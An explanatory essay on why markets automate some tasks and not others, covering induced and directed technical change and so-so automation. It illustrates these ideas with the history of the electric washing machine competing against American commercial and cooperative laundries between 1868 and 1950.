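# Why markets automate some tasks and not others, and what that implies for steering AI

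## How economists explain which tasks are automated

Automation happens when a machine or computer program takes over a task that people did before. A task is one unit of work, such as washing a load of clothes or answering a customer's call, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Economists study automation because it affects wages, employment and output, and lately because of artificial intelligence (AI). *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes AI as a technology platform that developers can use to replace people at their current tasks or to create new tasks for people to do.

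A task can be automated only if engineers know how to build the machine, but technical feasibility leaves a lot unexplained. In the fourteenth century, Chinese spinners had a sophisticated wheel that worked well for hemp, but they later gave it up and didn't use it for cotton. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites the historian Mark Elvin's explanation that labour in China was so cheap and abundant that the wheel wasn't profitable. Economists' accounts of automation mostly concern whether a machine is profitable, which depends on who pays for the work now, how much they pay, how many other buyers have the same need, and how much of the benefit an inventor can collect. The theory of induced innovation grew out of these questions. Its central claim is that the relative prices of labour, capital and materials influence what inventors work on.

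### Three decisions

A task is automated only after an inventor decides to develop a machine, a firm decides to make and sell it, and a user decides to adopt it. Sometimes one company makes all three decisions, as when a bank writes software for its own back office. More often different people make them, and any one of them can keep the task from being automated.

It's easiest to begin with the user, because the other two have to guess what the user will do. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and checks 20 invoices in that hour, so that each check costs the employer $2. A program can do the same check for $1.20, counting the licence fee, the computing and the staff who supervise it. The program also makes more mistakes than the clerk, and putting them right costs another 50 cents per invoice on average. That brings the full cost to $1.70, and the employer still saves 30 cents. The general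 rule is:

adopt if (machine's cost per unit of the task + cost of any loss in quality) < (hourly wage ÷ units a worker completes in an hour)

If the machine does better work than the person, the quality term is negative, which strengthens the case for automation. In an office where clerks earn $30 an hour, a check by hand costs $1.50, so the same program is not worth buying, even though the technology has not changed.

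Acemoglu applies a version of this rule, without the quality term, to a whole economy. He ranks all tasks by how much capital a machine needs to complete one unit, relative to the labour a worker needs. Firms mechanise every task up to a threshold, which rises when wages increase relative to the cost of capital. The economic historian Robert Allen has used the same reasoning to explain why the spinning jenny and the water frame spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high, but slowly in France and India.

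Economists call unpaid work that yields meals, clean clothes or care "household production". This work has no wage to put on the right-hand side of the rule, so we use the amount the household would pay to be rid of an hour of it.

A seller will offer a program only if it expects licence fees to cover the cost of producing, delivering and supporting it. In the invoice example, the employer would pay at most 80 cents an invoice for the licence, because computing, supervision and corrections already cost $1.20. If only a few offices need the program, the sales staff and help desk may cost more than the licences bring in, in which case the seller would not bring even a working prototype to market.

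The developer has to look further ahead, at all the users who might adopt and at the possibility that the thing never works:

expected profit = total savings × share the developer can charge for × chance of success − development cost

If firms across the economy check a billion invoices a year, the total saving before licence fees is $800 million. A developer who charges 50 of the 80 cents saved on each invoice collects $500 million. Competitors, imitators and hard-bargaining customers all push that share down. Development cost stays the same whether the program checks a thousand invoices or a billion, because ideas are "non-rival", a term the economist Paul Romer made standard, meaning that one firm's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. The number of buyers therefore matters far more to a developer than to a single user.

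### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

The economist John Hicks set out the classic version of induced innovation in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. When wages rise, inventors look for ways to use less labour. In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to the nineteenth-century United States, where he thought scarce labour had led manufacturers to mechanise faster than their British rivals.

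In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out a problem with the claim that higher wages lead people to invent labour-saving machines. A firm wants to cut its total cost, so when wages rise it will welcome any invention that saves a dollar, whether on wages or on fuel. Higher wages do give the firm a reason to buy more of the labour-saving machines that already exist, but they don't obviously give anyone a reason to invent new labour-saving machines rather than other ways to cut costs.

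Charles Kennedy offered a partial answer in 1964. Suppose wages make up 70% of a firm's costs and machinery 30%. An invention that cuts the firm's labour needs by a tenth lowers total cost by 7%, while the same cut in machinery needs lowers it by 3%. If the two inventions are equally hard to find, even Salter's firm, which cares only about total cost, should look for the first. So the direction of invention depends on each input's share of cost, which reflects both its price and how much of it the firm uses. A rise in wages doesn't necessarily push invention toward saving labour, since firms may respond by buying so much less labour that its share of cost falls.

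Acemoglu's 2010 paper contains, in effect, a modern version of Salter's worry. In an economy with perfect competition, where every firm picks its own technology and no firm's choice spills over onto others, firms will already have picked the technology that gives the most output net of cost. If labour then becomes scarce, they'll pick a different one, but the new choice can't count as an advance, because it would have lowered net output at the old supply of labour. On this view, American manufacturers' machines were different from those of British manufacturers, but not better. Scarcity can bring about a real advance only if something had kept invention below its best level beforehand, such as knowledge that leaks from one firm to another, or an inventor with a monopoly who earns only part of what an invention is worth.

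### Directed technical change

The modern form of the theory, directed technical change, centres on this separate inventor. Acemoglu developed it from the late 1990s in *Directed Technical Change* and related papers. Inventors in these models have a limited budget or a limited number of scientists, and they choose between lines of research by expected profit. Even if Salter's firm is indifferent between saving a dollar on wages and saving one on fuel, the direction of research still matters, because the inventor has to decide which of the two projects to work on.

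The standard model has two factors of production, which can be skilled and unskilled workers, or capital and labour. Call them Z and L. Each factor makes its own good with its own type of machine, and inventors hold patents on the machines. In his graduate course Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, derives the relative profit from a new Z-machine over a new L-machine:

relative profit = (price of the Z-good ÷ price of the L-good)^(1/β) × (Z ÷ L)

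Here β, a number between 0 and 1, measures the factor's weight relative to the machines' in making each good. The first term is the price effect. A machine is more profitable if it helps to make something expensive, which tends to favour the scarce factor. The second term is the market-size effect. A machine is more profitable if many people can use it, which favours the abundant factor.

The two pull against each other, because a more abundant factor makes more of its good and so lowers that good's price. How far the price falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs in use changes when their relative price changes by 1%. With technology held fixed, the price effect works out as (Z/L)^(−1/σ). Multiply this by the market-size effect, Z/L, and relative profit varies with

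(Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose Z doubles relative to L. The market-size effect then doubles the relative profit from inventing for Z, while the price effect reduces it by an amount that depends on σ. If σ is 2, the price effect multiplies relative profit by about 0.71, for a combined factor of 1.41, and inventors turn towards Z, the factor that has become plentiful. If σ is 0.5, the price effect multiplies it by 0.25, so relative profit halves and inventors turn towards L, the scarce factor. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel. When buyers can easily swap one input for the other, prices move little and the market-size effect is stronger, but when they can't, the scarce input becomes so expensive that inventing for it is more profitable.

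The same exponent governs how the two factors' shares of income change, so Kennedy's result still holds in the newer model. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) writes the inventor's incentive both as a ratio of shares and as Acemoglu's separate effects.

Acemoglu shows that in this model, when a factor becomes more abundant, the induced invention always raises relative demand for it, whatever σ is. This holds even when σ is below 1 and inventors work on machines for the scarce factor. The two inputs are then hard to swap, so making the scarce factor more productive mainly creates a need for more of the abundant one. If σ is above 2, the effect is strong enough that the abundant factor's relative wage ends up higher than before. Most estimates for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2, so this last result is more a possibility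 than a prediction.

Decent evidence suggests that inventors respond to such incentives. During the American Civil War, British mills lost much of their American cotton. Walker Hanlon found a burst of new spinning patents, apparently aimed at Indian cotton, which was relatively abundant but harder to prepare. The price of Indian cotton then rose relative to other kinds, as the theory implies when substitution is easy enough. In medicine, *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016) cites a finding by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn that more new drugs of a given type follow when an ageing or growing group of patients enlarges the market for them. Neither case involves a shortage of workers. The end of the Bracero programme for Mexican farm labourers in 1964 offers a more direct test of how inventors respond to one. Hémous and Olsen, reviewing the field in 2021, called the evidence on energy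 and the environment overwhelming and the evidence on labour "emerging".

Past research also influences which technologies get developed. If each invention makes the next one in the same technology cheaper to develop, and the competing technologies are close substitutes, the technology that starts ahead attracts the researchers and pulls further ahead. Economists call this path dependence. Hémous and Olsen's main example is energy, where a researcher who improves a part for a fossil-fuel power plant has a bigger market than one who improves a part for a solar panel, because there are more fossil-fuel plants. A temporary policy can then have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for the lagging technology to catch up.

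### When scarce labour encourages invention

The formula above concerns machines that help a factor do its work. Automation uses machines that take the work over, and a shortage of workers can make inventing such machines more or less attractive. Each hour saved is worth more because scarce workers earn higher wages. But there are also fewer workers to equip with new tools, and firms that pay high wages have less profit to spend on those tools.

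Acemoglu's 2010 paper gives a condition that determines which of these forces is stronger. Scarce labour encourages invention if better technology lowers labour's marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more hour of work, and discourages invention if better technology raises it. Acemoglu calls technology of the first kind "strongly labor saving". In most textbook growth models, better technology raises labour's marginal product, so those models imply the opposite of what Hicks and Habakkuk believed. Models in which machines replace people at tasks tend to support Hicks and Habakkuk, although even there Acemoglu needs a further assumption, such as a fixed supply of land, to get an unambiguous result.

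He works through a small example, in which an inventor chooses how far to shift production from labour to capital. With a market wage of 4, the index of automation settles at 0.75. If the government then imposes a minimum wage of 5, the index rises to 0.80 and employment falls by almost half. Total output can rise or fall. It rises if inventions are worth much more to the economy than to the inventor, because in that case there was too little invention before the minimum wage.

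Wages have risen along with technology for a very long time, which is an objection to the idea that better technology lowers the value of an hour's work. Acemoglu grants that this favours the textbook view. He replies that the whole stock of past inventions can raise wages while the next invention lowers them, and he builds a growth model in which both happen. The model shows that the two are compatible. Whether technology in a given industry is labour saving in his sense is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between the cotton mills of 1800 and an office today.

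Cheap capital can encourage automation, as expensive labour can. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, shows that wages can fall if abundant capital leads inventors to automate enough additional tasks. The conventional prediction that more capital always raises wages, because each worker has more equipment, depends on holding technology fixed.

### So-so automation

How much a machine helps the economy is separate from how much it hurts the workers it replaces. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) divide automation's effect on the demand for labour into two parts. The displacement effect is the loss of the tasks that machines take over. The productivity effect is the gain from doing those tasks more cheaply, which raises output and therefore demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

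One economic model of automation starts from the identity that the total wage bill equals value added times labour's share of it. In this model, automation always lowers labour's share, so the wage bill falls unless value added rises enough to compensate, which is not guaranteed. Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value added and 60% goes to workers. If automation reduces their share to 50%, value added has to rise by a fifth to keep the wage bill where it was.

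The size of the productivity effect depends on the cost saving, but employers have reason to adopt a technology even if it saves them little. For example, one program might cut the cost of checking an invoice from $2 to $1.90, and another might cut it to 20 cents, before licence fees, which only move money from buyer to seller. Both programs displace the same clerks, but the second saves 18 times as much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the first "so-so", meaning that they are good enough for firms to adopt but only slightly better than the people they replace. Their examples include automated customer service. On this account, a technology that saves a lot threatens workers less than one that saves little, because large savings create demand for labour elsewhere.

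High wages increase the saving from any given machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing and production workers are scarce, than in the United States.

New tasks for people can also offset displacement. As American farmers adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, labour's share of agricultural value added fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still grew. Activity moved from farms to industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and labour's share within industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as new factory and clerical jobs appeared.

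In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% and its hours of work per person by 8.2%, relative to other groups. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5%. Because these comparisons are between groups, they wouldn't detect a productivity gain that raised everyone's wages equally. They are therefore better evidence of who lost ground than of whether automation made workers as a whole poorer.

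### An office task and a household chore

An invented example illustrates the developer's rule. Checking invoices takes 50 million paid hours a year across the economy, at $40 an hour. A household chore takes 500 million unpaid hours a year, and households would pay $3 to avoid each hour. Suppose a developer could build a machine for either task that removes all the hours and costs almost nothing to run. For each machine, the developer must spend $200 million on development, has an even chance of success and can charge a quarter of the savings. The example includes only one year of sales to keep the arithmetic short.

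| | Office task | Household chore |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 50 million | 500 million |
| Payment to avoid one hour | $40 | $3 |
| Market value | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Developer's expected revenue | $250 million | $187.5 million |
| Expected profit | $50 million | −$12.5 million |

The chore takes ten times as many hours as the office task but has a smaller market. A sensible developer therefore automates the office task and not the chore, even if both are equally hard to automate.

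Suppose an hour freed from the chore is worth $15 to society. Automating the chore is then worth $7.5 billion, nearly four times as much as automating the office task, but the developer's calculation doesn't change. The difference between $3 and $15 might be an externality, meaning a benefit to people other than the buyer and seller, such as children who get more of a parent's time. It might also reflect poverty, since a household with little money can't offer much for an hour however badly it wants one. Or the person who controls the money may not be the person who does the chore.

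An economist who trusts people's own choices would object to the $15 figure. If a household won't give up $4 for a free hour, it presumably has better uses for the money, and an outsider who says the hour is worth more is substituting their own preferences. This objection is serious, and it is strongest where the buyer has enough money and also does the work. But it doesn't justify the developer's decision in this example. Even at $3 an hour, a 50% chance of saving $1.5 billion is worth $750 million, far more than the $200 million development cost. The project fails because the developer can collect only a quarter of the benefit. Valuing the hour at just over $4, instead of $3, would also make the chore worth more to automate than the office task.

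The office figure may also be too high. Society gains the full $40 from an hour of a clerk's time only if the clerk moves to other work worth $40 an hour. If the clerks move to work worth $25 an hour, the gain falls from $2.0 billion to $1.25 billion, which is less than the chore is worth at the households' own price. Employers have no reason to count that loss when they decide whether to buy the program. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu argues more broadly that markets are best placed to experiment with new technology but can still push it in the wrong direction.

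## The washing machine against the commercial laundry, 1900 to 1950

In 1900 an American family's clothes could be washed by a woman of the household, by a laundress who came to the house or took the clothes away, or by a power laundry. Power laundries were commercial plants that sent drivers to collect clothes and employed workers to wash them in steam-driven machines for a fee. Most were ordinary businesses, but customers owned a few. The electric washing machine arrived in 1907. It eventually won out over the laundries, but this took around fifty years, and for much of that time the laundries took in far more money than washing machine makers.

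Most household chores have no market price, so it is hard to check whether families follow the adoption rule when they consider a machine. Laundry, however, had several prices, and the wages underlying them differed a lot between regions.

### Washday

A weekly wash needed around fifty gallons of water, which someone had to carry and heat (Scott, 2020, *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*). The clothes then had to be soaked, scrubbed against a board, wrung out and rinsed, often more than once, before being starched and hung up. The job could take two days a week. *What Cleanliness Smells Like* (Greeney, 2019) draws on interviews with women who remembered boiling clothes in an iron pot over a fire in the yard.

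Families paid to avoid this work if they could. In northern cities around 1905, sending out most of the wash cost $1.00 to $1.50 a week, while the median man in manufacturing earned $10 to $12. Many households sent out only the men's collars and cuffs. In 1909 power laundries took in a little over $100 million, enough to pay for all the washing of about one million of the country's 20 million households. More than half of Americans lived in rural areas, which had no power laundries.

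The US Women's Bureau's *Women Workers in Power Laundries* (1947), a survey of 258 plants, describes what happened to a family's bundle of laundry. A worker marked every piece so that others could put the order back together. A large machine washed the clothes, and a spinning drum threw out most of the water. Workers then handled each piece separately. A typical crew for sheets had two women shaking them out, two feeding them into the ironing machine and two folding, while other crews pressed shirts. Payroll took about 52 cents of every dollar of revenue. The laundries had automated the washing, but much of what customers paid for was still hand work, which made the business sensitive to wages.

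### A sideline for farm-machinery makers

The home washing machine was an old idea. Judd (2023), in *Electric Washing Machine Is Introduced*, notes that the US government had granted between 4,000 and 5,000 patents for hand-operated washers by 1880. Hand-cranked machines already used all the main washing actions that electric machines later used. In 1907 two designers, Alva Fisher and O. B. Woodrow, each attached an electric motor to one of these older designs.

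This timing doesn't fit the simplest version of induced innovation, in which a shortage of labour leads to the invention. In 1910 the country had 520,000 laundresses working in private homes. Their number fell to 385,000 by 1920, as immigration fell sharply and war work drew women away. That shortage probably helped sell washing machines, but it came too late to explain their invention. A better explanation for the invention in 1907 is that electric motors were cheap and people had wanted to escape the washboard for at least a century.

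The first manufacturers included farm-machinery companies, which made washing machines in their off-season (Giblon, *From Fields to Homes*). Barn equipment sold best in June and July, and washing machines between March and May. A company could therefore use its factory, engineers and rural dealers to make and sell washers in months that would otherwise have been slow. Maytag, an Iowa firm that made threshing equipment, brought out a hand-cranked washer in 1907, an electric one in 1911 and a gasoline-driven one in 1915, according to Farm Collector's *Maytag Man*.

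Gasoline washing machines opened a market that electric ones couldn't reach. Only 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, and only 1.6% of farms had it even in 1920. But many farmers already owned a small gasoline engine, which they could connect to a washing machine with a belt. Makers often charged less for the gasoline version because the farmer supplied the engine, and one maker advertised a running cost of under 2 cents an hour. Commercial laundries didn't collect from these buyers, so the machine only had to be better than a washtub. Even in the mid-1930s, Scott finds, sales of gasoline washers grew much faster than sales of electric ones.

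Under the developer's rule, idle capacity lowered the cost of trying, and farmers, whose real incomes had risen by 40% between 1900 and 1920, could buy the machines. The rule's remaining term is the share of the benefit that a developer can charge for, and Maytag's share was unusually large. From 1917 it controlled the syndicates that managed the industry's basic patents, which covered the drive gear and the swinging wringer, a pair of rollers that squeezed water out of the clothes and could pivot from the washtub to the rinse tub. Its licensees made 85% of the powered washing machines sold in 1922. The licences also allowed Maytag to enforce fixed prices until antitrust pressure stopped this.

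Maytag's patent pool mostly let it collect on a design that already existed, although patents are supposed to encourage invention by letting inventors collect more of what their inventions are worth. The company was said to be stronger in legal services than in research, and after a successful new model in 1922 it sold essentially similar machines until the Second World War. Its last important patent claim survived until 1939, when the case reached the Supreme Court. Scott blames the industry's slow technical progress on its conservatism, but it's hard to say how much of that conservatism came from the patents. Refrigerator makers invested heavily in research over the same years.

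### Laundries and machines in the 1920s

Scott cites trade estimates that households spent $236 million on power laundries in 1919 and $700 million in 1928. Sales of electric washers rose much less, from $67 million to $108 million. At $80 a year for an average family, the laundry figure implies about nine million customers in 1928, compared with around 5.7 million homes that used an electric washer in January 1929.

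A laundry bill recurs every year while a machine lasts for many, so a year's laundry receipts will look large next to a year's machine sales even if the two are equally popular. Comparing the number of families is fairer, but the $700 million behind that count looks too high. In Scott's own table, power laundries took in only $526 million in 1929, from customers of every kind and excluding dry cleaning. Households later made up about 60% of the trade. If that share also held in 1929, families spent some $316 million, which at $80 each is just under four million families, fewer than owned machines. But many customers sent out only shirts or sheets and paid less than $80, so the true number was probably higher. Greeney puts it at a quarter of the population by 1929, or roughly 7.5 million households. The evidence supports the claim that laundries were still a serious rival after twenty years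 of electric washers, but not that they were clearly ahead.

The same table, with average prices worked out from its sales figures, shows what happened next:

| Year | Power-laundry receipts | Washer sales | Washers sold | Average washer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | $360.5 million | $103.5 million | 726,000 | $143 |
| 1929 | $526.2 million | $107.9 million | 956,000 | $113 |
| 1933 | $278.6 million | $59.9 million | 966,700 | $62 |
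| 1940 | $431.8 million | $113.2 million | 1,552,700 | $73 |

Laundries did better than washers in dollar terms over the period, but the number of washers sold more than doubled because their average price had halved. The washer was hardly a failure, since by the early 1940s over 60% of homes with electricity, or about half of all homes, had one. But it spread slowly compared with the electric refrigerator, which was in 1% of wired homes in 1925, when washers were in 24%, and had overtaken washers by 1940 despite costing more than twice as much.

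Part of the explanation is that laundries and washing machines mostly served different people. White-collar families in cities used laundries. Washing-machine salesmen did best among blue-collar families, who couldn't afford to send out the whole wash and still did it by hand on a washboard. These families were easier to persuade than women who already sent all their washing out.

Families still needed a lot of persuading to buy a washing machine. In 1927 the sales manager of Easy, a large manufacturer, said that 70 to 75% of its sales came from house-to-house selling. Maytag had about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen that year. They offered to do a family's wash for free, and Maytag's rule of thumb was that six demonstrations led to three machines left on trial and one sale. Most buyers paid in instalments. Salesmen compared the weekly payment with the weekly laundry bill, and a 1940 trade article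 advised them to leave out the cost of running the machine, since the customer would seldom think of it.

Selling this way was expensive. In 1937 a Sears executive said that Sears could sell a machine for $89.50 that was equivalent to one a leading manufacturer's dealers sold for $155. The dealer's margin on the $155 machine was 58.7%, or $91, which left $64 for everyone further up the supply chain. Sears took 35.2%, which left $58. So nearly all of the difference in price was the cost of selling, and dealers spent more on selling the machine than on buying it. The trade itself called the method "forced selling", although home demonstrations did give people real information about an unfamiliar product.

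The laundries fought back with much the same tactics. They sent out salesmen and offered cheaper grades of service, such as "damp wash", which came back clean but wet and unironed. In 1925 their trade association began a four-year advertising campaign with a budget of $4 million, which it raised to $6 million a year later. When washer salesmen claimed that laundries wore out clothes, laundry salesmen replied with stories of women whose hands had been caught in power wringers. The two industries' trade associations agreed to truces in 1927 and 1933, but neither truce held.

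### Why the machine didn't save more time

Before the automatic washer, someone had to stay with the machine. It rubbed or churned the clothes, which had been the most exhausting part of the job, but it didn't rinse and wring them on its own. The user fed each item through powered rollers between stages, and with many models she also filled and emptied the tubs by hand. Scott concludes that these machines removed most of the drudgery but a much smaller share of the time laundry took.

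Not all the evidence agrees. In one comparison that Econlife reports, electricity cut the time for washing a 38-pound load to 41 minutes, and the time for ironing it from more than four hours to an hour and three quarters. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of doing the laundry. Even on these favourable figures, a woman with electric appliances spent over two hours on one load, mostly ironing, while a family that paid for full laundry service got its clothes back ironed.

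A worked example shows what this meant for a family that already used a laundry. Suppose that it pays $80 a year, buys a washing machine instead, and then spends six hours a week on the wash. The six hours are an assumption. The family saves

$80 ÷ (6 hours × 52 weeks) ≈ 26 cents for each hour of its own work

and that is before it has paid for the machine. If a $113 machine lasts ten years and uses $10 a year in electricity and repairs, the saving falls to about 19 cents an hour. Manufacturers tended to leave such costs out. In 1922 the Hurley company, which made Fisher's machine, paid the household-efficiency expert Christine Frederick to write a booklet comparing the costs of machine and laundry, and Scott points out that it included nothing for depreciation or repairs.

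Women who worked in Boston's power laundries in 1934 commonly earned 30 cents an hour. A woman who could get paid work at that rate would have done better to take it and keep sending out the wash. Most married women couldn't choose to work six more paid hours a week, so an hour might have been worth well under 30 cents to them. Even so, 19 cents an hour is a poor return on a tiring job, which helps explain why a family with enough money would stay with the laundry. The Depression changed this for some white-collar families, who needed the cash more than the time.

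A family that washed by hand had no laundry bill to save, but for about $21 a year the machine spared it the scrubbing and perhaps some hours of work. If the machine saved two hours a week, each hour saved cost about 20 cents. So the same machine could be a good purchase for a factory worker's household and a bad one for a manager's, even though the manager could afford it more easily. This fits a 1935–36 survey, which found that washer ownership rose only weakly with income, while ownership of refrigerators and vacuum cleaners rose steeply.

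### Cheap labour in the South, small homes in New England

If expensive labour encourages people to buy machines, washing machines should have been rare where laundresses were cheap. Evidence from the South seems to support this. Among families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500 in 1935–36, 12% of those in large Southern cities owned a powered washer, compared with 37% in large New England cities. *Factors Affecting Wages in Power Laundries* (Nienburg and Blair, 1936), a survey of 348 laundries in 22 cities, found that women laundry workers typically earned 14 cents an hour in most of the Southern cities, less than half the Boston rate.

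Black women did most of this work in the South, and independent washerwomen charged so little that even many blue-collar white families hired one. Wages were low because employers kept Black women out of most other jobs. Heavy washing was also considered beneath a white woman's dignity, a custom that went back to slavery. Maytag closed its Atlanta branch in 1930, and in 1932 a utility company's demonstrator reported that white women in her area didn't care about washing machines and Black women couldn't buy them.

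It's difficult to separate the effect of low wages from that of custom, because racial discrimination produced both. But Southerners used power laundries heavily even though those laundries weren't particularly cheap, which suggests that the custom mattered in its own right. Nienburg and Blair found no consistent relationship between what a laundry paid its women and what it charged the public. Laundries in Boston and in Jacksonville, Florida, both charged 10 cents a pound for a bundle washed and machine-pressed, although the Boston laundries paid 30 cents an hour and the Jacksonville laundries paid 14. Output per worker was generally lower in the South, but by less than wages were, so Southern laundries took in more for each dollar they paid their production workers ($4.33 in Jacksonville, $3.02 in Boston).

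Yet Southerners used power laundries heavily. In 1947 the laundry industry's institute and Procter & Gamble surveyed urban families across the country. In the South, the poorest region, 48% of these families were power-laundry customers, compared with 43% in the East, 36% in the Far West and 24% in the Midwest. Only 36% of Southern urban families had a washing machine, against 61% nationally and 76% in the Midwest. Cheap labour had kept machines out of white families' homes, where a family member would have had to work them, but the South's power laundries were full of them.

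Commercial laundries and washing-machine dealers both used racism to attract customers. Greeney describes how steam-laundry owners encouraged doubts about the cleanliness of non-white laundry workers, and argues that this later made white families more willing to wash at home. Washing-machine dealers went further. In 1928 a shop in Birmingham, Alabama, reportedly sold 187 machines in a month, mostly by canvassing, with a pitch that Black servants were unsanitary. The trade press reported the method with approval. The Birmingham case also shows that the custom of having Black servants do the washing could give way when a salesman set one racial prejudice against another.

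New England is harder to explain by wages, because its laundry workers were the best paid in Nienburg and Blair's survey and its families still bought few washers. Scott's explanation is a lack of space. A wringer machine needed rinse tubs beside it, which could triple the floor area required, and homes in the larger New England cities often had no basement or big kitchen. In the same income bracket as before, ownership was 8% in the region's metropolitan areas, 37% in large cities, 54% in medium-sized ones and 64% in small ones. This pattern fits Scott's explanation but doesn't prove it, because big cities also had more laundries within easy reach, and a dense delivery route is cheap to run. In the South there was almost no such difference between large and medium-sized cities.

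### What changed after the war

In 1935 two young inventors developed a washing machine that ran the whole cycle unattended. They found no backer within the industry and went to Bendix Aviation, which launched the machine in 1937. Maytag didn't sell a fully automatic washer until 1949. The usual account of induced innovation doesn't explain this well either, since wages in the mid-1930s were low and servants were easy to find. Bendix, an aircraft-parts company, had one advantage over Maytag in that it had no wringer-machine sales to put at risk.

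The automatic changed the worked example more than any plausible price cut on the older machines could have. If it reduced the family's own work from six hours a week to two, the $80 laundry bill would come to 77 cents for each hour of that work, three times as much as before. The automatic also did away with the separate rinse tubs. Scott writes that the home machine won out over the commercial laundry in the 1950s, when automatics became affordable. By 1958, according to Judd, an estimated 90% of homes had a washing machine of some kind. About half of homes already had one in 1941, so the automatic doesn't account for the whole rise. But it could appeal to people who had been able to pay someone else to do their washing. The 1940 trade article had described about a quarter of the women who sent their washing out as unwilling to take a washing machine even as a gift.

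Laundry workers' wages rose in the same years. The prevailing rate for women in Chicago's power laundries was 25 cents an hour in 1934, and by 1945 their average pay was 61 cents. In Jacksonville pay rose from 14 cents to 37. Payroll was about half of revenue, so doubling wages would add roughly half to a laundry's costs unless each worker washed more clothes. Arwen Mohun, whose history of the industry Jepsen (2000) reviews in *The Laundry Business*, thinks the main reason for its decline was a growing middle-class belief that families should do their washing at home, and puts rising labour costs second. Scott also stresses privacy. But millions of families had put up with strangers handling their sheets in the 1920s, so the wish for privacy seems to have mattered most once a machine made it easy to satisfy.

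Private laundresses became more expensive too. In *Routine Personal Services*, Stigler (1956) estimated that a full-time servant's earnings rose by 165% between 1940 and 1950, against 132% for all workers. The number of servants per thousand families fell from 60 to 34. As Black women found other work, the share of those with jobs who were in domestic service fell from 60% in 1940 to 42% in 1950. Stigler doubted that wages alone explained the fall in the number of servants, because family incomes had risen almost as fast. He put more weight on household technology and on the shrinking share of income that went to the richest families, who had employed most of the servants.

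Housing probably helped as well, given the evidence from New England. Social History Portal's *Steam Laundries*, another review of Mohun's book, describes a post-war middle class that washed at home in houses it owned, while people without their own house or machine went to the laundromat. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the first self-service laundry opened in Fort Worth, Texas, in 1934, and unattended all-night ones had appeared by the late 1940s. Credit is a weaker explanation. Families bought about 75% of Maytag's machines and 95% of Hurley's on instalments in the 1920s, so a lack of credit wasn't what held the washing machine back before the war.

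Commercial laundries were growing in the 1940s, although some accounts have them collapsing much earlier. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013) summarises the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, the usual source, as showing that they peaked in the 1920s and that the electric washer then killed them. Their receipts fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1933, but so did much of the economy, and they recovered. Stigler's figures, which include rug cleaners in most years, put employment in power laundries at 264,669 in 1929, 195,322 in 1933, 254,355 in 1939 and 316,820 in 1948. During the war the laundries had more customers than they could serve. Time reported that one in Cleveland limited people to three shirts a week, and that laundries in Detroit paid for advertisements asking the public to wash at home. In 1945 the industry's sales reached a record of about $650 million, though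 the Women's Bureau estimated that this was still less than 10% of all the laundry work it might have done.

From 1929 to 1948, employment in laundries grew by about a fifth, roughly in line with the population. That suggests the industry had stopped growing faster than the population but was not yet in decline. The total may also hide an earlier loss of household customers, because laundries relied more and more on washing for institutions after the war.

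## Cooperative and shared laundries, and why most failed

A family's washing machine stands idle for most of the week. A commercial laundry kept its machines busy, but its customers also paid for drivers, profits and a lot of hand ironing. Neighbours could instead own or use machines together. Americans tried this at various times between the 1860s and the 1920s, mostly without lasting success. In Sweden, shared laundry rooms became a normal part of blocks of flats, and many are still in use.

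### The house on Bow Street

In 1868 Melusina Fay Peirce, a housewife in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began a series of articles in the *Atlantic Monthly* that introduced the term "cooperative housekeeping". She wanted groups of 12 to 50 women to do their cooking, laundry and sewing in one well-equipped building and charge their husbands ordinary retail prices, cash on delivery. The women who did the work would earn what men earned for skilled work. Some would be former servants, who would have to buy shares out of their wages.

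Hayden (1981), in *The Grand Domestic Revolution*, traces Peirce's attempt, the Cambridge Cooperative Housekeeping Society. It first met in May 1869, and its supporters included Harvard professors and their wives. By October, 33 women and two bachelors had signed its prospectus. The society rented a house on Bow Street, where the laundry was running by the spring of 1870. Peirce took over the laundry that summer and broke even. But only 12 of the 40 member households ever used the laundry and the store, and the kitchen never opened. The society closed the house by April 1871.

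Peirce blamed the society's failure on what she called "husband-power". One husband, a well-known abolitionist, refused to let his wife "cooperate" to make other men comfortable. Another let his wife pay her subscription if she promised never to attend a meeting. In the end, a "Council of Gentlemen" that Peirce had accepted as a check on the society's finances voted unanimously to dissolve it.

Most of these stories come from Peirce, who had an obvious reason to blame others. She also admitted that a few men had supported the society loyally, and she had realised by October 1870 that many of her acquaintances had joined without meaning to see it through. She spent several months of that winter in Europe with her husband. The laundry may also have saved households little. Peirce expected cooperative housekeeping to replace private cooks and maids, but while the society's kitchen stayed shut,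 a household that used the laundry still needed its cook, who may have done the washing too.

### Washing at the creamery

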